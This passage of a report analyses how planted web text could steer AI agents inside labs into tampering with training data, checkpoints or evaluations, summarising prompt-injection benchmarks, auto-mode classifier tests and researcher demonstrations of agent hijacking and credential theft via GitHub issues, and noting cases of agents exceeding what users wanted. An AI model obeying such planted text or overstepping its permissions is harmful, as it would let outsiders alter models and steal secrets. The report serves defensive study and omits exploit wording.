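# Web-browsing agents inside AI labs as an attack path into training infrastructure

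## How planted text could reach a training run

AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now use the large models they train as agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a command line or a code repository. An agent may read documentation on the public web and then edit the code that prepares data for the lab's next model.

That combination gives outsiders a possible route into training, because anyone can publish a web page. If an agent treated text on a page as an instruction, and had permission to change the systems the lab uses to train and test its models, the page's author could in principle alter a model without breaking into the lab's network. Researchers have studied parts of this route for several years. It is harder to know whether the whole route would work against a real lab, because labs don't publish many of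 the relevant facts. This report uses public evidence: controlled tests, demonstrations, recorded attacks, scans of download sites, incident reports, tampering experiments and the labs' own disclosures. It describes attacks by type and omits the wording of planted text and the steps of exploits.

### What agents do inside labs

Some of the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which uses its own model, Claude, to write code. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, on October 26. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, Anthropic states in the prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, but does not define a contribution. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote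 more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before it released its coding agent in February 2025.

A count of code doesn't show who decided what to write. Anthropic tried to measure this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). As Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), the company estimated that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work and collaborates on more than 90%. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no part of the measured work in which Claude operated fully on its own.

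IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and models carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned each a level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic was therefore using its own model to rate its own model's role in the work. The resulting estimate that Claude leads 26% of internal AI research and development is rough, but the rise from under 1% in February is probably more reliable.

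Exposure to planted text depends more on the number of agents than on their share of the work. Reuters also reported that Anthropic had publicly said about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. That figure counts all agents on the platform, whether or not they can open outside web pages, so it is closer to an upper limit on the number exposed there than an estimate.

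At least one AI agent at a leading lab has worked with access to live training jobs. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade after which training jobs crashed by the tens of thousands. While the crashes continued, an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster, the linked computers on which the jobs ran. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, found the debugging flag behind the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, where Anthropic would have expected two to three days. Anthropic chose this single example to illustrate speed, and does not say in its account whether Claude could also read the web at the time or how long it kept the access.

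Labs also have a strong reason to keep using agents this way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published with a majority of the most informative evidence redacted at Anthropic's request. Still, a lab that gains nearly this much from its agents will be slow to take away their browsers or write permissions.

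### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that someone places where a model will read it, so that the model takes it as an instruction. It works because of how a language model receives its input.

Programmers normally keep commands and data apart. For example, a program can send a database the query first and the customer's name afterwards, as a separate value, so nothing in the name can change the query. This practice can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which someone hides a command inside data sent to a database. A language model has no such separation. Before each step, the software around an agent joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the page the agent has just fetched and the output of its tools into one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). The model computes what comes next from the whole sequence. Developers put markers between the parts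 and train the model to give a user's words more weight than a web page's. But the model learns this weighting from examples, so it is only a tendency, sometimes a strong one, and no separate program inside the model enforces it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection the way they did SQL injection.

Agents often have to follow instructions they find on a page, such as those in installation guides, bug reports and error messages. An agent told to ignore all such instructions would be nearly useless. The agent therefore has to judge which ones serve its task, and an attacker tries to make it choose wrongly.

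Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison popularised the name that September. In those early cases, the person typing to the model supplied the hostile text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which a third party leaves the text in a page or document and the victim's model fetches it. The paper's attacks succeeded against several systems, including GPT-4. From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind.

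How much harm follows depends on what the model can do next. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent partly by two abilities that a plain language model lacks, keeping state over many turns and changing its surroundings through tools. An agent that obeys planted text may therefore edit a file, where a chatbot would give a bad answer. An agent with long-term memory may also carry the text into an unrelated session weeks later, and Chu warns that there may be no detectable anomaly either when the agent reads the text or when the text takes effect. Across the survey's 116 papers, Chu traces every attack at the tool-use layer to one cause, "principal trust inversion" (a principal is the party on whose authority a program acts). Chu classified the papers alone, with no second coder, but the diagnosis fits what one would expect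 of a model that receives its input as a single stream.

### Datasets, checkpoints and evaluations

Training infrastructure is the clusters, storage, code, package mirrors (internal copies of public software) and test systems that a lab uses to train and evaluate models. An outsider who wanted to influence a model through this infrastructure would have three main targets.

A dataset is the material a model learns from, including web text, books, code, answers written by paid experts, and text generated by other models. Scripts, rather than people, usually download this material, remove duplicates and junk, and write the result to storage. Engineers and their agents maintain the scripts. A small mistake in the code can have a large effect, since a single filter may run over billions of documents. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or changes training data so that the trained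 model behaves as the attacker wants. The result may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Nobody can read the whole dataset to check it. Once a model has learned from bad data, the surest remedy is to train again from an earlier point, which can take weeks of computing for a large model.

This section groups training environments with datasets. Each environment is a task with a scoring rule, and a model practises the task through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A mistake in the scoring rule rewards the wrong behaviour on every attempt.

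Checkpoints are saved copies of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Normally only the training program writes them, on a schedule, so that a run can resume after a crash, and the lab later makes a release from one of them. Engineers and agents have many reasons to read or copy a checkpoint but few to alter one, so an unexpected write should stand out more than an edit to a data script that changes often. A lab can also record a cryptographic fingerprint when it saves the file and compare it later, which detects changes made after saving but not problems that arose earlier in the run. If engineers notice a bad checkpoint, they lose the computing time since the last good one. Otherwise they may release a model with altered weights, since inspecting the weights will not reveal the change.

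An evaluation is a test of a model's ability or behaviour. It includes the tasks, the answer keys, the container images (packaged software in which the tasks run) and the grading code. Researchers write these or adapt them from public benchmarks, and agents help to find out why a model scored badly. Tampering with an evaluation misleads the lab about a model without changing the model's weights. The lab might miss a dangerous ability, for example, and release a model that it would otherwise have held back. A test is usually easy to repair and rerun, but a released model is hard to withdraw, and a lab that has published the weights for download cannot recall them.

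### The five links

For planted text to alter any of these targets, five things must all happen:

1. The agent reads the planted text.
2. The agent follows it.
3. The agent can write to something that matters.
4. The change passes review.
5. The change takes effect before anyone catches it.

An ordinary task illustrates each step from a web page to a training run. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to read a text-processing library's web page, then update a data-cleaning script for the library's new version. Neither the task nor the page contains anything malicious.

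An agent reads planted text when it opens the page containing it. The lab controls whether the agent can open that page by setting its outbound access, meaning the network connections it may make to outside systems. An agent with only an internal copy of the documentation would never see the live page. Recorded attacks and scans of model hubs (public sites, such as Hugging Face, for downloading models and datasets) help show how much hostile material is in circulation. Labs' disclosures about network access help show how much of that material their agents could encounter.

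An agent may read a web page that gives a function's new name and recommends a different setting, and correctly make both changes. This is harmless, but harmful instructions work by the same mechanism, in which text from outside changes what the agent does. To measure the harmful case in controlled tests, researchers plant text, run the agent many times and report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent followed the planted instructions. Demonstrations on coding tools already in use give some idea of whether these results carry over to real products.

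The agent's account permissions determine what it can write to. If it is working on a private copy of the script in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its code can reach, it has not yet changed anything the lab relies on. An agent with permanent write access to the shared repository or data storage could change far more than one script. The evidence on this step comes mostly from labs' disclosures about permissions and their incident reports.

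A person or an automated system then reviews the edit. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. A reviewer who looks only at the edit sees a renamed function and a new setting, but not the web page that prompted them. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with the code that Claude produces, so review matters more as the figures above rise. Relevant evidence includes disclosures about review and cases in which a bad change got through.

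Finally the script runs, perhaps overnight, and a training run uses its output. If the document count looks odd in the morning, an engineer can restore the old script and clean the data again. Otherwise the model trains on that output. Tampering experiments show how large a change must be to affect a model's behaviour, and incident reports give some sense of how long a fault can go unnoticed at a lab.

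In symbols, the chance that one planted text alters a model is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅,

where each p is the probability of that link given that all the earlier ones held. An attack success rate from a controlled test is an estimate of p₂ alone, so even a high one is compatible with a very small P. A small P is not quite reassuring either, because agents read a great deal. Take invented figures: if one attempt in ten got past each of the four links after reading, one exposure in 10,000 would end in an altered model. A lab whose agents met planted text 10,000 times would then have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

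The exposures are correlated, although that sum treats them as independent. Thousands of copies of one model are likely to react similarly to the same text, and a reviewer built on that model may have the same weakness. A given text might therefore fail everywhere or work in many places at once.

### Three causes that reports often mix

Accounts of problems with agents often fail to distinguish between planted text, malicious software and models that overstep. An outsider uses planted text to influence what a model does. A malicious package or file contains code that runs when an agent or a human engineer installs or opens it, so the attacker doesn't need to influence the model. Pickle, a common Python format long used to store model weights, can contain such code. A model can also overstep with no outsider involved, by working around a restriction or accessing a system it didn't need for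 the task its user gave it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and disclosed six, according to Reuters. Such reports are not evidence of an attack unless they identify one.

The remedies only partly overlap. Narrow permissions help whatever the cause. Installing software only from a mirror that the lab has checked is a good defence against malicious packages, but not against instructions planted on a web page. Filtering web pages for hidden instructions will not restrain a model that oversteps unprompted. Chu similarly criticises security research in general for using the label "adversarial inputs" for both mathematical perturbations of a model's input and poisoned documents in an agent's memory, although the defences belong in different parts of the system.

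An incident with one cause can provide limited evidence about another. When a model oversteps and changes something it should not have, the incident shows what its permissions reached and how long the lab took to notice, but very little about whether the model would have obeyed a stranger's web page. When an agent installs a malicious package, the incident shows that outside material can get in, but doesn't test whether the agent would follow planted instructions. The causes can also be difficult to tell apart afterwards. A log that holds only the agent's commands may look the same whether the agent overstepped or obeyed planted text, so an investigator also needs a record of everything the agent had read.

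## Controlled tests of whether agents follow planted text

The second of the five links, whether an agent follows planted text it has read, is the easiest for outsiders to measure. Researchers need a model, a realistic task and people willing to write hostile text, but no access to a lab. The many published success rates vary widely. In the summer of 2026, two tests of the same model in the same product gave 0% and up to 80%. The gap comes mostly from differences in who chose the attacks and what counted as an attack.

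### A competition with 271,588 attempts

In March 2026 Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI models, published the results of a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The UK AI Security Institute and several labs sponsored it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

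Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and the attacker one place to write, such as an email, a code comment or the description of a proposed code change. There were 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools in areas such as shopping and home automation, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Gray Swan set some of the coding scenarios in copies of TRL and veRL, two open-source libraries for training language models with reinforcement learning. For a public test, these are fairly close to the work that agents do on a lab's training code. The harmful action was always close to the agent's real task. For example, an attacker might plant text instructing an agent that was fixing a bug to insert a backdoor into the code.

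In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and did not mention it in its final reply. The reported success rates are therefore lower than the rates at which agents carried out the action. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and 8.5% of attempts against it succeeded, the highest success rate for any model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%, although it and other robust models such as GPT-5 carried out the action in 1% to 3% of attempts. Inside a lab, how often agents carry out the action may matter more than the success rate, since people are unlikely to read the final replies of thousands of agents closely.

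More capable models were not reliably safer. Among Anthropic's models, the larger ones resisted better, with Sonnet 4.5 following the planted text in 1.0% of attempts and Haiku 4.5 in 1.3%. But Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed it in 4.8%, a little over half Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, although the two score about the same on a benchmark of hard science questions. Across all the models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance, and it could easily be due to chance. They think a company's training methods matter more.

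Coding agents followed planted text least often, in 2.51% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for agents that operate a screen and 4.82% for those that call other tools. The researchers built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding tools, and they suggest that these scenarios look more like the material in the models' safety training. If so, a lab's agents may resist well in a familiar-looking repository but less well when they use internal tools unlike anything in their training.

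To see how well attacks transfer between models, the researchers reran 2,679 successful ones against all 13 models and two others. Only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro fell for 16%, down from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 44 attacks in the set that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates between 44% and 81%, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A lab therefore can't assume that an attack is harmless to its own agents just because someone wrote it for another company's model.

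These rates could overstate or understate the risk in real use. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages that a stranger publishing a web page would lack. Gray Swan also turned off the filters that some companies put around their models and disabled step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. These conditions probably raised the rates. But attackers had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several steps. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not a forecast of rates in real use.

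### Text that changes the task instead of replacing it

Most attacks in such tests command the agent to do something its user didn't ask for, which gives the model and any filter something to recognise. An attacker could instead leave the task unchanged and plant a false fact that makes the agent do it wrongly.

In November 2026, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon built a benchmark for an attack they call task tampering (*Beyond Instruction Override*, 2026). In one case, an agent must settle a buyer's complaint about a damaged item. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the authorised amount as $1,074.99. The agent would issue a refund anyway, so the attack changes only the amount. In 31 of the benchmark's 90 cases, the agent maintains an open-source code repository and the attacker is an outside contributor.

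Zhang and colleagues count planted text as prompt injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whatever its wording. Each test case states which source has that authority, so there is always a right answer that the agent could find. The team wrote up to six kinds of attack for each case, all aimed at the same harmful result. One kind states a goal for the agent to pursue, as earlier benchmarks mostly did. The others misstate the rule that governs the decision, the options available, the consequences of an action, the meaning of something the agent has observed, or the current situation.

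Without any defence, the attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs, averaged over five models. Attacks that stated a goal worked 15.0% of the time. False rules did better, at 21.2%, and so did false claims about the current state, at 18.6%. The gap grew once the team added defences:

| Defence | Goal attacks that succeed | False-state attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
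| Filter that removes suspicious text | 2.4% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| Policy on which tools and arguments the agent may use | 12.4% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| Tracking the origin of every value | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

The filter works well against commands but much less well against false statements, which read like ordinary data. The tool policy hardly helps, because the attack uses a tool the agent was supposed to use anyway. Origin tracking, which allows only trusted fields to set important values, is the only defence that stops nearly all attacks, but it also blocks most of the useful work. Simpler defences that only change the prompt don't stop all attacks, even when the planted text is a plain command. *pikit* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such defences on a coding agent and found that they cut the attack success rate from 6.00% to 1.69% on average, with none reducing it to zero.

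The five models in the Amazon benchmark are fairly old, and newer ones may do better. Still, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11.1% of these runs, compared with 1.0% of attempts in the Gray Swan competition. The two tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but they suggest that training a model to refuse planted commands may not stop it from accepting planted claims as true.

The data-cleaning script from the previous section shows how this could matter for training. A library's own web page is an authority on the new name of a function, but not on how strictly a lab should filter its documents. If the page recommended a filtering threshold and the agent used it against the lab's own settings, that would be task tampering. Zhang and colleagues would class a deliberately false statement about the library itself as misinformation, which an agent can usually detect only by checking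 another source.

### Scores for newer models

Every model in the competition now has a successor, and the companies' own tests suggest that resistance to planted commands has improved. In its June 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the card, reports that 0.41% of adaptive attacks succeeded in coding, against 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text after each failure, here with 200 attempts at each scenario.

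Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, alongside its *System Card* of September 1, 2026. A LessWrong review of the card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, describes a further improvement in resistance to indirect prompt injection.

System cards are a poor basis for comparing companies because each company picks its own attacks and scoring. For GPT and Gemini, tests that run the same attacks on several companies' models are more useful. The competition is one such test, and the reruns of its successful attacks added a newer Google model, Gemini 3 Pro. The newest such comparison of Claude and GPT comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned for Claude Code, its coding agent.

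### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask its user before it ran most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which suggests that many were clicking without reading. In auto mode, a classifier, a model used only to sort actions into safe and unsafe, approves or blocks commands instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans from August 14, and also uses it internally.

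Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written when the feature was new, describes two layers of defense. A probe scans whatever the agent's tools return, such as a web page, and adds a warning if the content looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. A classifier then judges each action the agent proposes. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the web page or the agent's explanations, so planted text can't reach it directly and a compromised agent can't persuade it by explaining its actions.

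In that design, an agent could read files and edit anything inside its project folder without a check by the classifier, on the grounds that people can review such edits later through version control. This is sensible for most programmers. In a lab, however, the classifier would never examine a small change to a data-cleaning script in the agent's own project, so only later review could catch it. The classifier mainly guards against actions such as deleting shared data or sending secrets outside.

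Anthropic's best-known evidence for auto mode is a study of 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a coding task in a test environment, and partway through, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more permission requests.

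Auto mode allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Having a tired human review what the classifier allowed would therefore have added very little. But the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so engineers guarding a training run might do better. The study also tested command review, not prompt injection, because nobody planted any text for an agent to read.

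The classifier did worse in other tests. When auto mode was new, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the missed cases, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Later Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic never saw.

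Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each, for 720 attempts on each model. The attacks had been tuned to beat Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not part of the test.

| Model | No automatic review | Automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

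OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so the result for OpenAI's review may be out of date. Trajectory Labs also connected both products to the web through its own simple browser tool, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions.

The 0% result is weak evidence of how well auto mode works. The average of 0.09% over the three Claude models fits two successes in 2,160 attempts, and the difference between two successes and none could easily be luck. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks in this test, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch. In Codex, where the model followed planted text more often, automatic review cut the attack success rate by more than two thirds.

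### What no success in 720 attempts means

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in 720 attempts is then (1 − p)⁷²⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.0042.

A result of zero is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 further attempts is

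1 − (1 − 0.0042)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

The test therefore does not rule out a 98% chance that at least one of 1,000 such attacks would fool a lab's agents.

The 0.4% is an upper bound, and the true rate could be far lower. A rate of 0.01% would produce no success in 720 attempts about 93% of the time, and 1,000 further attempts at that rate would have only about a 10% chance of at least one success. The test can't distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.01%, so the 98% is not a prediction.

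The attempts were also not independent. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and a text that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. In the extreme case, if all ten runs of each scenario always agreed, the test would contain only 72 separate results, and the ceiling would rise to about 4%. The competition provides a rough check on how much outcomes cluster by scenario. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.5% succeeded. If these attempts had been independent and evenly spread over the 37 scored scenarios, about 30 scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Uneven effort explains some of that gap, but some scenarios were probably much easier than others.

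The formula also overstates the chance that at least one of 1,000 agents follows the same planted text, because copies of one model tend to react alike.

More fundamentally, the ceiling applies only to attacks like the 72 in the test. Repeating the test any number of times would not show how the agent handles a different kind of attack.

### Rehberger's demonstration

Within weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, tested the 0% result against a different kind of attack, designed for the purpose. He asked Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to summarise a web page that he controlled. The page led the agent to download some files, and in 60% to 80% of runs, hostile code among them ran on the machine as a side effect of the agent's own work.

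Rehberger acknowledges that the sample was tiny. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two arrangements of a variant succeeded in three of five and four of five. The 80% figure comes from the four in five, and its 95% interval runs from about 28% to 99%. Even the low end is far above 0.4%. These results don't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, because this attack was not among the 72 scenarios.

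Willison (2026), in a post on the demonstration, pointed out that in a few runs Claude noticed something was wrong and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The classifier had earlier allowed the action that started the program. A lab shouldn't rely on a compromised agent to contain an attack.

Three days after his post, Willison added a reader's objection that this was not prompt injection in the classic sense, because Claude never followed a malicious instruction from the web page. He agreed with the reader, hyperpape, and prefers to call it a "confused environment attack" because the agent did reasonable things in surroundings that someone had arranged to make them dangerous.

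The objection is correct on the usual definition, so Rehberger's result doesn't show that Opus 5 obeys strangers' commands 80% of the time. Nor does it refute the claim that Opus 5 resists them. Among the causes separated in the previous section, it falls between planted text and a malicious file, because the page influenced the agent's actions but the harm came from code. The authority-based definition in the Amazon benchmark might well include it. The label makes little practical difference to a lab, since a page on the open web still led to an outsider's code running with the agent's permissions. Crosley adds that a system looking for planted instructions would find none in such a case.

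AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports a successful attack on auto mode that did use planted instructions. The attack also worked against the equivalent mode in Codex. The affected models included Claude Sonnet 5, which had a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic told Rehberger the feature was working as designed. By Crosley's account, Anthropic saw auto mode as a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and saw operating-system isolation and limits on outbound access as the real boundary. Anthropic narrowed what auto mode approves on its own in an update a few days later, but did not claim in the release notes that the changes would have stopped this attack.

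### Whether resistance is enough

The case for relying on trained resistance and classifiers is stronger than it was a year or two ago. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison in the summer of 2026 that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and that auto mode carries far less risk of prompt injection than the average human reviewer. Some evidence from outside the company also supports it. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Most programmers instead click "approve", which the study of testers suggests gives almost no protection.

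Rehberger and Willison reply that defenders can't rely on an average against a deliberate attacker, who will look for the one approach that works, as Rehberger did, and can then reuse it. They recommend running agents in a sandbox with restricted outbound access, monitoring them, and keeping passwords and keys out of reach. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, and that models have become much harder to fool. He would still not deploy a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

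The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Anthropic itself advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and in its reply to Rehberger, it puts the boundary where he does. They differ mainly over how much an ordinary user should worry. Resistance and a classifier are probably enough for someone whose agent works on a personal project with backups and no valuable secrets. The argument for isolation is far stronger for a training cluster at a leading lab, because it is a much more attractive target and the damage could be much harder to undo.

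The public tests left out several conditions that affect how strong the attack would be inside a lab. Outside researchers tested released models with standard or simulated tools. A lab's agents may run on newer, unreleased models, use internal tools that outsiders have never seen, and hold wider or narrower permissions than a typical programmer. No test included a lab's engineers or automated reviewers checking a change before it took effect.

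Crosley cites the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that sandboxes solve only a small part of the problem when agents need outside information to be useful, because something still has to judge what the sandbox lets through. A sandbox would have contained Rehberger's attack, but it would do much less against task tampering, in which the agent reads a false statement and then makes a wrong change to something the lab wants it to change. An agent that maintains a data pipeline must be able to change it, so the lab also has to check the changes.

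## Researchers' demonstrations on coding tools in use

Rehberger's attack on auto mode is one of many public demonstrations against coding agents. Typically, a security researcher finds a way to steer a product already in use, or run code through it, from outside and reports the problem. The vendor fixes it or declines to, and the researcher publishes.

A demonstration proves that an attack was possible against one version of one product. It is weak evidence of how often such attacks would work, because researchers seldom publish their failures and many work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. But a demonstration uses a real product with its real permissions, which most controlled tests only simulate.

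These cases also mix two of the causes separated earlier: planted text that steers the model, and hostile code that runs without the model's help.

### Issues and pull requests

Programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing and developing code, report bugs in "issues" and propose changes in "pull requests". Anyone with an account can usually open either on a public project, so both are easy places to leave text for an agent to read.

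Rehberger tried this in June 2025 on ChatGPT Codex, OpenAI's cloud-based coding agent, days after OpenAI gave it internet access. *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the test. Internet access was off by default, so he turned on a preset that limited Codex to 71 domains for installing software. He then asked Codex to investigate an issue containing his planted text. Codex downloaded and ran his program, which gave him full control of the machine, including its source code and stored settings. The preset didn't stop the attack because one of the listed domains also covered servers that anyone can rent.

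OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as "Not Applicable" the day he sent it, though its documentation warned users about the risks of internet access. The machine he controlled held a user's project, not OpenAI's internal systems.

Aonan Guan found a similar weakness in three agents that run automatically on GitHub: Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Developers give these agents keys and tokens and let them respond to whatever arrives in a repository. VibeCodeHQ reports that text planted in a title or comment could hijack all three. According to BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, Anthropic released a fix 39 days after Guan's October 2025 report, and a fix for Copilot came 24 days after his February 2026 report. All three vendors paid him bounties of $100 to $1,337, but none published an advisory, so teams still running old versions had no public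 warning from the vendor that they needed to update.

In July 2026 Manifold Security demonstrated an attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects. Microsoft offers a server that connects an AI assistant to a team's project data so that the assistant can, for example, answer questions about pull requests. *Invisible Ink* (2026) describes how the researchers hid text in a pull request's description, where a browser doesn't display it but an assistant still reads it. The assistant then leaked data from projects it should not have accessed. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, explains that this was possible because the assistant acted with the developer's permissions. Microsoft had built a guardrail, but it didn't cover pull request descriptions, and accounts from the next day report no fix.

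ThreatCluster's *Azure DevOps MCP Server Vulnerability Enables AI Agent Hijacking* (2026) adds that the agent could start pipelines, the automated jobs that build, test or release software, in restricted projects. This is more worrying for a lab than a leaked document, because pipelines can change systems. However, an outsider would first need permission to open a pull request, which a private project normally prevents.

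### The vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged of Novee Security came closest to a lab's own systems. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, he presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran them in their own GitHub repositories, with default settings. In *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, Witts (2026) traces all three to one kind of mistake, in which one part of the software marked something as safe and a later part with more authority relied on that label.

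In Anthropic's case, a planted GitHub issue let Meged run code, read files and steal GitHub and Anthropic API credentials, according to *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026). Anthropic patched the flaw, Meged found another, and after a second patch he found a third. Anthropic eventually assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. One of the later attacks sent stolen data out through requests to a Hugging Face repository, SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports. AI researchers use Hugging Face constantly, so a lab would find the site harder to block than an unknown server.

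Google rated its flaw 10.0, the top of the standard severity scale, and redesigned Gemini CLI's rules for what to trust. In Codex, an attacker could leave instructions in a file during one stage of an automated job, and a second stage with more authority would load them as trusted. OpenAI split the job into isolated stages and documented the file as untrusted input. These fixes protect the vendors' own repositories, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 other public repositories.

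The Codex flaw shows that sandboxing an agent during one stage doesn't help much if a more powerful program later trusts the files the agent wrote.

### Repositories and setup instructions

An agent that sets up an unfamiliar project must read the project's instructions and usually run some of its code. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, June 2026) showed how an attacker could exploit this. Hall and Engelbrecht, who work with 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, asked Claude Code to get a newly copied project running. Claude Code followed what looked like routine setup instructions, and one of the project's scripts fetched a hostile command from outside and ran it. The attacker gained the developer's access to the machine, along with any keys stored in its environment.

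Hall and Engelbrecht argue that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the hostile command, because it was never in the repository. This is slightly overstated, since a script that runs whatever it downloads is itself a warning sign. A careful reviewer might well object to it, though an agent trying to finish a setup task evidently may not. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users everything a setup command will run, including anything it fetches. They report no response from Anthropic.

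Several related attacks also start with a malicious repository, but they don't all need to fool the model:

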